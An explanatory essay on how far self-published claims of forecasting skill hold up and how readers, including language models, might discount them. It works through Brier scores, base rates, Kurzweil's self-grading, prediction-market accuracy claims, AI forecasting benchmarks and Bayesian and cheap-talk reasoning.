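# Can language models appropriately discount self-published claims of forecasting skill?

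## What is a claim of forecasting skill, and what can make it misleading?

A claim of forecasting skill is a statement about how well someone predicts the future, such as a prediction market's accuracy score or a start-up's announcement that its software beats human experts. Many of these claims are self-published, meaning that they come from the forecaster or a company that profits from the forecasts, and nobody outside has scored the same forecasts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in many such claims, and people ask the models whom to believe. A model discounts a claim appropriately if it lowers its confidence in the claim by an amount that fits the source and the evidence. No published experiment appears to have tested exactly this ability, so the evidence has to come from related work.

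People already lean on models for judgements about the future. Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which about a fifth of Americans looking for financial advice turned to AI. Many other questions contain a forecast without looking like one. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) gives the examples of asking a chatbot about the risks in a business plan, or whether new tariffs will survive in court. (Its author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, so he has a stake in the point.)

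Forecasters and their employers wrote much of the published material on who predicts well. Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Asterisk quotes Polymarket's chief executive calling his site "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now" and Kalshi's advertising calling prediction markets "quintessential truth machines". In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) repeats claims that founders made to him at an industry conference. One said they had an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another said they were beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander allowed that the stock-market result could be luck, but said he believed all of them. Posts like this circulate founders' figures under the name of someone with less to gain from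 them.

A claim can reach a model through its training text, a page it retrieves, or the prompt. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. That text may include a forecaster's press release and every article that repeated it. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training that adjusts the model's behaviour. Either kind of training may leave a trace of the claim in the parameters, but the model no longer has the source page when a user asks a question. In retrieval, software searches the web or a document store while the model is answering and adds the results to the text the model is working from, usually with the address and author still attached. A claim can also be in the prompt itself, as when a user pastes in a forecaster's brochure and asks whether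 to subscribe.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came out right. It is hard to interpret without the base rate, which is how often that kind of event happens. If 95 out of 100 questions like "Will this government fall before the end of the month?" resolve "no", someone who answers "no" every time, without reading the questions, can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

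Something very like this happened in 1884, when J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the counts:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert also calculated that 100 warnings issued at random would have caught about two tornadoes (100 × 51 / 2,803). Finley caught 28, so he had real ability. The 96.6% figure made his forecasts look nearly perfect but didn't show that ability. The term "hit rate" can also mislead. In meteorology it means the share of events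 that the forecaster caught. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* uses this definition, by which Finley's hit rate was 28 out of 51, a little over half.

Most serious forecasters now give probabilities, which are usually scored with the Brier score. For a single question, the score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) gives the example of a 70% forecast, which scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of what happens.

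On the 100 questions above, stating 5% every time gives 95 errors of 0.05² and five of 0.95², which add up to 4.75 and average 0.0475. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in general, a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b). Forecasting skill is accuracy beyond that of this simple rule, so the score to beat on this set is 0.0475. Skill is commonly expressed as 1 − B/B₀, where B is the forecaster's score and B₀ is the simple rule's. A forecaster who scored 0.038 here would have a skill of 0.2, meaning a fifth less error than the simple rule. The comparison slightly favors the simple rule by assuming that someone knew the base rate in advance, but guessing 10% every time would still score 0.05.

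This makes most rules of thumb unreliable. An analyst quoted on Marginal Revolution calls a Brier score below 0.125 good and below 0.1 great. The person who answers 5% to every question scores well below 0.1, and so counts as great. On questions as uncertain as a coin toss, where always answering 50% scores 0.25, a forecaster who scores 0.2 has shown real skill but earns neither grade.

Calibration is a different property, which forecasters have if the events they give about a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Firms like to cite it, but it is easy to achieve without knowing which outcomes are more likely. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and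 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster has a better Brier score (about 0.0085 against 0.0099) but worse calibration, because 20% of the front-runners won, not 10%. The choice of measure can therefore determine which forecaster looks better. After a Vanderbilt University study reported that Kalshi got 78% of its markets right, the company's head of media relations replied, in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, that calibration was "the true way to measure accuracy" and that Kalshi's was almost perfect.

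### How an honest-looking figure can flatter

If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right by luck and have a perfect record to publish. A single forecaster can create the same selection effect by making 200 predictions and listing only the best 40. Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found that the poor predictors often picked out a few hits and used them to promote their next predictions. Contest results can also mislead, because a forecaster who wants to come first does better by betting boldly than by stating honest probabilities. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who said he did this. For a similar reason, they expect the top system on an AI leaderboard to look better than it is.

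A vaguely worded prediction lets the person who made it decide whether it came true. "Computers will transform medicine by 2020" could be scored as correct in almost any world. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's often-repeated accuracy figure of 86% includes 12 predictions counted as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu scored the same list and got 7%. A difference that large comes mostly from how the predictions were scored.

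A forecasting score also depends on how hard the questions are. Alexander gives the example of a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. In practice, easy questions can pad a record. A system that scores 0.20 on 100 hard questions, where lower is better, can add 900 near-certainties at 0.01 each and report an average of 0.029. This can happen unintentionally if the question set already contains many easy questions. Paleka and colleagues consider a set that is half coin-toss questions and half rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who cannot predict the rare events but is moderately good on the coin tosses averages about 0.1 and ranks higher.

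Timing matters just as much, since it takes little skill to call an election once most of the votes are counted. Polymarket's score of 0.0581, which Marginal Revolution reports with admiration, comes from prices 12 hours before each market resolved, when many of the questions were presumably nearly settled. Marginal Revolution compares it with 12-hour rain forecasts, which score perhaps 0.05 to 0.12. The lead time is the same, but the questions are unrelated, so the comparison can't show which forecaster has more skill. For markets with over $1 million in trading, the score is also worse at 12 hours (0.0256) than a full day ahead (0.0159). Forecasts should not get worse as the outcome approaches, so either the two numbers cover different sets of markets or there is a mistake somewhere.

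A claim to forecast better than the experts depends on which experts are used for comparison. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a margin indistinguishable from chance. They beat a team of all 274 bots by 12.08 points a question. The same tournament could therefore be used to support a headline that humans are far ahead or one that machines have caught up.

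Sometimes the comparison group is out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, finds several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated since, which it lists among its caveats. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". The objection is fair, though Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters' reputation, so we would expect it to object. A comparison can also mislead when only one side's forecasts are adjusted. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, describes a system whose Brier score of 0.0934 narrowly beat the human crowd's 0.0952. The system's makers had applied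 a statistical correction to its probabilities but not to the crowd's. Before the correction, it had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

Of the methods that can exaggerate forecasting skill, backtesting is the most particular to AI. A developer tests a system on events that have already happened, for instance by asking a 2026 model who will win the 2024 US election. This avoids waiting months for real outcomes, but the model's training text may describe what happened. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only what they could have known before January 2023. The models still did better on questions whose outcomes fell within their training period than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. In the cleanest comparison, two models answered the same set of questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training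 covered the outcomes, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose training did not, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can make a backtest score misleading. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the leak-free forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. This multiplies the error by (1 − w) and the Brier score, which squares the error, by (1 − w)². If w is one half, the score falls by three quarters. For example, a leak-free forecast of 40% for an event that then happened scores 0.36, while moving it halfway to certainty makes it 70%, which scores 0.09.

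The standard test for whether a model's score reflects leaked outcomes is to compare its scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Zhang and Stadie ran this test on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes. Four of the five still failed, apparently because models legitimately know more about the period around their cutoff than about later months. The test can therefore give false alarms, and Zhang and Stadie prove that it can also miss real leaks. To measure a leak, an auditor needs something from outside the backtest, such as a second model known to be free of leaks.

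Even a model with no memory of the outcome can sometimes deduce it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a tester in 2025 already has the answer, it must be no. Such problems matter because, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, most claims that bots equal the best humans have relied on backtest results that nobody has reliably reproduced on live questions.

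### False, misleading or uncheckable

Discounting every published figure by the same percentage would be a mistake, because some figures are false. For example, a forecaster might get 60 forecasts right and report 80. Such a figure should be disregarded entirely, and anyone who discovers that it is false should also trust the source's other claims less. But discovering this usually takes an independent check, in which someone who did not make the forecasts scores them.

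Finley's 96.6% was a correct count, so questioning his honesty would not have shown Gilbert why it was misleading. Readers can often put such a number in context by comparing it with what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. The comparison can also count in the forecaster's favor. Gilbert's arithmetic removed the impression that Finley's forecasts were nearly perfect, but it also showed that he had correctly forecast 28 tornadoes, when chance alone would have produced about two correct forecasts.

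The claim that $35 became $2 million may be accurate. As Alexander tells it, though, the figure rests on the founder's word, and readers have no data with which to check it. Under the policy of the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, a firm that makes an objective claim without "a reasonable basis" is acting deceptively, even if nobody has shown the claim to be false. The parallel with forecasting is imperfect, because a forecaster may have excellent records and keep them private. A reader who can't see those records can judge the claim only by who is making it, what they stand to gain and how often such claims hold up. Working out how much these factors should change the reader's belief takes a separate calculation. The forecaster could remove the guesswork by publishing each forecast, with its date, before the outcome is known. If publishing would have had almost no downside, the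 failure to do so is also some evidence against the claim.

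## How well do self-published forecasting records survive independent checks?

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published at the end of 1998, Ray Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later decades. Kurzweil and several outsiders have since graded the 2009 predictions, and their scores range from 30% to 94% correct.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 twice in 2010. The first score was in a reply to a blogger who had listed seven predictions that looked wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil answered that the book contained 108 predictions for 2009, of which 89 were "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. He had not yet released the analysis behind this count. When he did, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) divided the same book into 147 predictions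 and graded 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that other people still repeat. His score had dropped by eight points, although 2009 was already over when he made the first count. Most of the drop came from the "partially correct" group, which grew from 3 to 17.

Kurzweil's score for his own accuracy was partly a forecast. In a report dated October 2010, he graded 12 predictions "essentially correct", a grade he gave to those he thought "likely to come true in the next year or couple of years". He later defined the grade as having come true in 2010 or 2011, in a reply to a critic that is reprinted in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012). He defended one prediction, that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009, by pointing to a machine that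 IBM planned to switch on in 2012. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, his score would be 78%.

The most careful outside check was a volunteer project. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, first graded ten randomly chosen predictions and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then recruited nine volunteers to grade 172 statements from Kurzweil's book on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. They marked 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a site where volunteers earn points, graded more harshly, marking 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

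| Grader | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 from the book | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 from the book | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 from the book | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | 172 from the book | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The first four rows cover the same book and the same target year, so they measure nearly the same thing. Luu's 7% is less comparable because he graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, not the 147 predictions behind the 86% figure. An article repeating the 86% figure had cited the Wikipedia list as its evidence.

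People who grade the same book can disagree this much partly because there is no agreed definition of a single prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who graded this as two predictions marked the first false and the second true, for a score of 50%. A grader who treats it as one prediction, and requires all of it to be right, gives zero. Graders can also differ on how to count related errors. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, one grader might count four failures and another might count one.

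Kurzweil also read his own words generously. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct because he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. The book predicted people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil called this essentially correct, and got close to a dozen by counting the printer on the desk and noting that many devices contain more than one processor. He also defended his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, although the same passage of his report cites analysts who expected chips made with one of the main 3D techniques to reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

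Some of the disagreement may be about facts. One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that ordinary graders don't know how far the newest products have spread, and that Kurzweil overestimates it. This would be easy to test by showing the graders Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many change their marks.

Even the way grades are combined affects how accurate a record appears. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for the book's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The results were worse, with half of all grades an outright "false" and only about a quarter "true" or "weakly true". "True" alone made up 12%. Luu averaged the grades for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". The volunteers often disagreed, so the "true" grades were spread across many statements that others had graded lower.

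Kurzweil has a reasonable case on several points. He complained that critics picked out a few failures and ignored the rest, and one critic had listed five false predictions and three true ones out of more than a hundred. He was sometimes strict in grading himself, marking his prediction of self-driving cars wrong even though Google's test cars had already driven 200,000 miles. He made his predictions by decade, so he thought it unfair to fail one for arriving a year late, especially when his opponents had expected it to take many decades or never happen. He also published his reasons for every grade, so outsiders can say exactly where they disagree.

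Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The second half of this verdict is better supported than the first. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but when a commenter asked for the chance rate, nobody could supply one. Some of the predictions were bold and others fairly safe, so without a base rate, neither 86% nor 30% shows how much forecasting skill Kurzweil had. The comparison does show how far to trust his grading, since outsiders accepted between a third and a half as many of his predictions as he did.

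### Kalshi and the inflation figures

Prediction markets leave less room for this kind of argument because each contract has written rules for deciding the outcome. In December 2025, Kalshi announced a research arm and its first in-house study, whose leading result was that "Kalshi beats Wall Street overall", by 40% (Kalshi, 2025). Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi's mean absolute error was 40.1% lower than that of consensus forecasts, which summarize what professional economists expect, between February 2023 and mid-2025. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss in either direction. A translated copy of the report on ChainCatcher shows that "overall" referred to a single statistic, the yearly rise in US consumer prices.

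Kalshi also announced that its forecasts "match or beat" the consensus 85% of the time a week ahead. Copying the consensus every month would score 100% on that measure. Its third reported result was a 50% lower error during "shocks", when forecasts turned out to be far from the truth. If Kalshi chose those months by how badly the consensus had missed, almost any forecast that differed from the consensus would have a good chance of looking better in them. Nobody can identify such months in advance, either.

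Two months later, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, Northwestern University and Johns Hopkins University published their own check, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), using Kalshi's trading data since 2022. A set of contracts gives a probability for each possible inflation figure, so they could take the mean, the median or the most likely value as the forecast. They compared these forecasts with the Bloomberg consensus on the day of each release and, for the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, with futures prices. The average errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

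| | Benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core prices (no food or energy) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Interest-rate decisions | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Kalshi did forecast consumer prices better than the consensus. Its error was 15% lower using the mean and 22% lower using the other two measures, compared with the 40% that the company reported. The 22% advantage is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual standards. The two studies cover different periods, and Kalshi's combined several lead times while the economists used the day of release, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap. The word "overall" is a bigger problem, because Kalshi and the consensus were about equally accurate on core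 prices and unemployment.

Kalshi's record on interest rates looks perfect, but its advantage over futures comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut and Kalshi's prices correctly leaned towards the half point. About five months ahead, Kalshi was roughly as accurate as the professionals the New York Fed surveys. That is still a strong result for a young market, and Diercks and colleagues found no comparison in which Kalshi was significantly worse.

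They also tested something close to Kalshi's claim that its calibration is almost perfect. If Kalshi's probabilities are right, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of its forecast distribution. The forecasts for core prices and interest rates passed this test. For consumer prices and unemployment, low values came up slightly too often, by a margin that chance would produce about 3% to 6% of the time. The economists called the forecasts "fairly well calibrated", a favorable judgment but weaker than Kalshi's own claim.

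### Polymarket and the 2024 election

Polymarket's best-known accuracy figure is 94.1%, measured four hours before a market closes. A month ahead, it is around 90%. ForkLog's *Polymarket’s Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert* attributes both figures to a dashboard by Alex McCullough, a data specialist whom Polymarket interviewed for its blog. The admiring post on Marginal Revolution also relies on his work. The dashboard, the blog, the news story and the economist's post therefore all rest on one person's analysis, though a reader or a language model might count them as four endorsements. Like Finley's 96.6%, the 94.1% figure is reported without a base rate.

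Clinton and Huang report much less flattering numbers in *Prediction Markets?*, a study of more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. On the eve of the election, according to the abstract, 93% of markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

News reports described these figures as the share of markets that each site got right, but the test was only whether a market did better than chance. If chance means even odds, a contract priced at 55 cents passes if the event happens, and so does one priced at 99 cents. The percentages don't measure how confident the markets were or how large their errors were, so they don't contradict a good Brier score. They also don't contradict McCullough's 94%, which covers other subjects as well as politics.

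The ranking also partly reflects which questions each market listed. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), by a colleague of Clinton and Huang at Vanderbilt, explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket list many niche contracts, such as the exact margin of victory or whether a candidate will say a certain word in a speech. These contracts were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of market, Polymarket and Kalshi did not differ significantly in accuracy, although PredictIt was still more accurate than both. More trading did not make a market more accurate.

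Clinton told DL News that accuracy wasn't really the point of the paper. He was more concerned that the exchanges priced the same event differently and that their daily price changes had little to do with each other. The prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract should add up to about a dollar, but Good Authority reports that they didn't on 62 of the 65 days before the election. This kind of evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on who won. Two exchanges that give different probabilities for the same event can't both have the best available forecast, whatever accuracy they claim.

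A single event can't do much to separate a forecast of 60% from one of 50%. Polymarket gained a lot of prestige from favoring Trump when other forecasters had the race closer to even, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, Scott Alexander argues that the result should hardly change anyone's opinion of its accuracy. He had been 90% sure that Metaculus was more accurate than Polymarket, and after the result he went down to 88%. That shift implies that Trump's victory was only about 1.2 times as likely if Polymarket's forecast was the better one.

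Diercks and colleagues cite a more favorable 2025 study by Burgi, Deng and Whelan, which examined the full range of Kalshi's contracts and found them valuable for forecasting nearly all events. This seems compatible with Clinton and Huang's results, since a market can be informative on most subjects and still be poor on novelty bets in the last weeks of an election.

### A competitor's test

Polymarket's chief executive has claimed that it is the most accurate thing mankind has. One better forecaster would be enough to refute that claim, and Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says it has one. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compared the superforecasters' and Polymarket's probabilities that interest rates would rise, fall or stay the same at 25 meetings of the American, European, British and Japanese central banks. The superforecasters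 had the better Brier score on 76% of days. Averaged by meeting, they scored 0.102 and Polymarket scored 0.126 (lower is better).

Karvetski works for Good Judgment, so this is also a self-published claim, but it is better than most. It compares both sides on the same questions on the same days, and he says he included every day for which both had forecasts. The comparison covers 1,756 daily forecasts, but forecasts for one meeting barely change from day to day, so the evidence is closer to 25 results than to 1,756. Karvetski gives no margin of error. Good Judgment also already knew that its forecasters did well on central banks, and the result may not extend to elections or sports.

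The superforecasters' record has some outside support. Karvetski quotes Financial Times journalist Joel Suss, who wrote in October 2025 that superforecasters "continue to beat the market" on interest rates. Suss compared them with financial markets, not Polymarket, so his comparison doesn't settle the dispute between the two companies.

The superforecasters' original reputation has a stronger basis. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament for university teams. The agency set the questions, collected the forecasts before the outcomes were known and scored them itself, so the teams could not pick their best results afterwards. The Good Judgment Project, from which the company grew, won. *Superforecasting* (2015), by the project's co-leader Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that the project beat the official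 control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Most readers know those figures from this book, which one of the winners co-wrote, but IARPA had its own scores and stopped funding the other teams after two years, which it would have had little reason to do if the results had been mostly publicity.

### AI forecasting systems

In 2024, several groups reported that language models had matched or nearly matched human forecasters. The more modest claims held up better. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) described a system that searched for news articles, reasoned about them and combined several forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better), so the title described the result fairly.

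That September, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, announced a forecasting bot that it called superhuman. On 177 questions from Metaculus, the bot was right 87.7% of the time and the crowd 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

FutureSearch replied in *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting* (2024), which declared the company's own AI forecasters as a conflict of interest. One of its main objections was that the systems could search the web while answering questions about the past, and might find pages written after the supposed forecast date. Readers could check this without trusting FutureSearch, because it concerned how the tests worked. The first ForecastBench results, published the same autumn, also had superforecasters clearly ahead of the best model, so readers who had heavily discounted the word "superhuman" in 2024 were right to do so.

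A discount that suited claims of AI forecasting skill in 2024 would be too large in 2026. Judging by the summer 2026 results from ForecastBench and Metaculus, AI now forecasts roughly as well as the best human forecasters, a claim that was premature in 2024. Neither test shows AI clearly ahead of them, as "superhuman" would ordinarily imply.

### Would a single discount have worked?

Cutting every self-published figure in half would have corrected some records but not others. Kurzweil's 86% would have become 43%, almost exactly what the first group of volunteers found, and Kalshi's 40% advantage on inflation would have become 20%, which is within the range the economists measured. But a reader who applied the same discount would have expected Kalshi to beat the consensus on unemployment by 20%, when the two were about equal, and would have needlessly halved the Good Judgment Project's winning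 margin. For the AI forecasters, the right discount changed within two years.

In these cases, the more control forecasters had over how their accuracy was measured, the more their figures shrank when someone else measured it. Kurzweil decided what his predictions meant and then graded them. Kalshi had fixed outcomes, but chose which statistic to call "overall". The Good Judgment Project chose neither the questions nor the scoring rule. Self-interest doesn't explain the difference, since all of the forecasters had plenty to gain. Five or six cases are too few to turn this pattern into a formula, and all of them were prominent enough for someone to check. The average start-up's accuracy claim is never checked, and it could easily be worse.

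## How much should a reader discount an unverified claim of skill?

A reader has to work out the discount case by case, because no single percentage would have corrected the claims of Kurzweil, Kalshi and the Good Judgment Project alike. One way to do this is with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, which requires the reader to estimate how much more likely a skilled forecaster is than an unskilled one to publish the claim.

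### The calculation

Suppose that 10% of forecasters are skilled, and that 80% of the skilled and 40% of the unskilled advertise themselves as "90% accurate". Out of 1,000 forecasters, 80 of the 100 skilled ones and 360 of the 900 unskilled ones make the claim. Of those 440 forecasters, 80, or 18%, are skilled.

Odds make the arithmetic quicker. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the forecaster is skilled and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a skilled forecaster would produce this evidence divided by the chance that an unskilled one would. Here the ratio is 80/40 = 2, so the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of 18%, as before.

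| Evidence | Skilled who produce it | Unskilled who produce it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of skill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim both groups make equally often | 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |
| "90% accurate", published by the forecaster | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| Passing an independent audit | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% |

These percentages are invented, and a different base rate would give different answers. If only 5% of forecasters are skilled, the claim raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled to about 10%, and passing the audit raises it to 46%. If 20% are skilled, the results are 33% and 80%. Passing the audit is much stronger evidence in every case because so few unskilled forecasters pass, even though skilled forecasters are no more likely to pass than to advertise. It still doesn't prove skill, since 45 of the 900 unskilled forecasters would pass.

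The calculation depends on who would publish the claim, not on the advertised figure of 90%, so a claim of 95% is no better as evidence if the same people would make it.

A reader can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. The four apparent endorsements of Polymarket's 94% figure aren't independent, because they all rely on the same analyst. If a reader gave each one a ratio of 2 and multiplied them, the product would be 16, and four repetitions of one claim would carry as much weight as an audit.

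### How many tries were there?

A forecaster with no skill can sometimes truthfully claim high accuracy. If 100 people each guess ten coin flips, each has about a 1.1% chance of getting at least nine right. The chance that at least one person does so is 1 − (1 − 11/1,024)¹⁰⁰, or about 66%, and that person can truthfully advertise at least 90% accuracy.

A claim of nine correct forecasts out of ten is weaker evidence of skill the more attempts it was selected from. Suppose ten questions are as uncertain as coin flips, and a skilled forecaster gets 80% of such questions right. The skilled forecaster has a 38% chance of getting at least nine right, 35 times a guesser's chance. If the reader chose the forecaster and the questions in advance, a score of at least nine should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the forecaster is skilled from 10% to 80%.

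Suppose a firm quietly produces 100 sets of forecasts and publishes only the best. With no skill at all, it will have a nine to publish 66% of the time. A skilled firm will have one at most 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.5, and the reader should put the probability of skill at no more than 14%. The advertisement is the same and true in both cases, so readers who don't know how many attempts there were have to allow for the possibility of many.

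### Combining the source with the claim

It can help to think separately about how strong a claim is and how reliable the person making it is. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to combine the two, drawing on work by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. If r is the probability that the source is reliable, then the chance of hearing the claim when it is true is

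r × (chance that a reliable source makes it) + (1 − r) × (chance that an unreliable source makes it).

The reader does the same sum assuming the claim is false, and divides the first result by the second. This gives an ordinary likelihood ratio, so the reader needs no special rule to account for doubts about a source.

There is a limit to how much a partly reliable source can change a reader's mind. *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) considers a source with a 60% chance of being reliable and assumes that an unreliable source is as likely to assert something as to deny it, whether or not it is true. A listener who starts at 50% can then reach at most 80%, however strong the reported evidence. This is because the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 4, so a reader who starts with a 10% belief that a forecaster is skilled can reach at most 31%.

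Self-published claims should have a lower ceiling, because unreliable forecasters are more likely than not to praise themselves. If they always claim to be skilled, the ratio is at most 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the ceiling drops to 22%, whether the claimed accuracy is 90% or 99.9%.

An extravagant claim can also lower a reader's trust in its source. In Oaksford and Hahn's set-up, suppose a reader is 60% confident that the source is reliable, and the source then asserts something the reader had thought only 1% likely. A reliable source would rarely say such a thing, so the reader's confidence should fall to about 3%. A founder who reports turning $35 into $2 million is in roughly this position until someone produces the trading records.

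People weigh source and content together, though not always as the theory recommends. Hahn and colleagues gave 120 students a message praising an energy drink, which came from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. Testimonials from athletes changed the students' beliefs more when they came from the watchdog. When the message cited laboratory results, such as a 6% improvement in running speed, the source made no significant difference. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with their account, and with 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But students who got the spam email had no other source for the laboratory results, so they had reason to doubt those too.

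### When talk costs nothing

The calculation so far assumes a rate at which unskilled forecasters boast. Economists try to derive that rate from what the speaker wants. They call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the messages become less informative as their interests diverge.

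*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple numerical version that fits forecasters well. Skill can take any value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reader wants to estimate it correctly, and the forecaster wants the estimate to be too high by an amount b. If b is 0.01, the forecaster can credibly distinguish seven levels of skill. The number falls to four when b is 0.04, three when it is 0.08 and two when it is 0.12.

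With b at 0.12, a forecaster can credibly convey only whether their skill is above or below 0.26. The reader will guess the middle of the range, which is 0.13 for "below" and 0.63 for "above". A forecaster at exactly 0.26 would like the reader to guess 0.38, and both guesses miss that by 0.25, so this forecaster has no reason to prefer either message. Forecasters with less skill prefer "below", and those with more prefer "above". A more detailed scale would not be credible, because forecasters just below a cutoff would claim to be above it. Once b reaches 0.25, no message is informative.

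A forecaster who sells subscriptions usually wants to look as skilled as possible, whatever the truth. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) lists speakers whose preferences don't depend on the facts as a special case. If a particular claim brought in more subscribers and carried no penalty, every forecaster would make it, skilled or not. The claim would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the reader's estimate at 10%. Polymarket's description of itself as the most accurate thing mankind has is close to such a claim.

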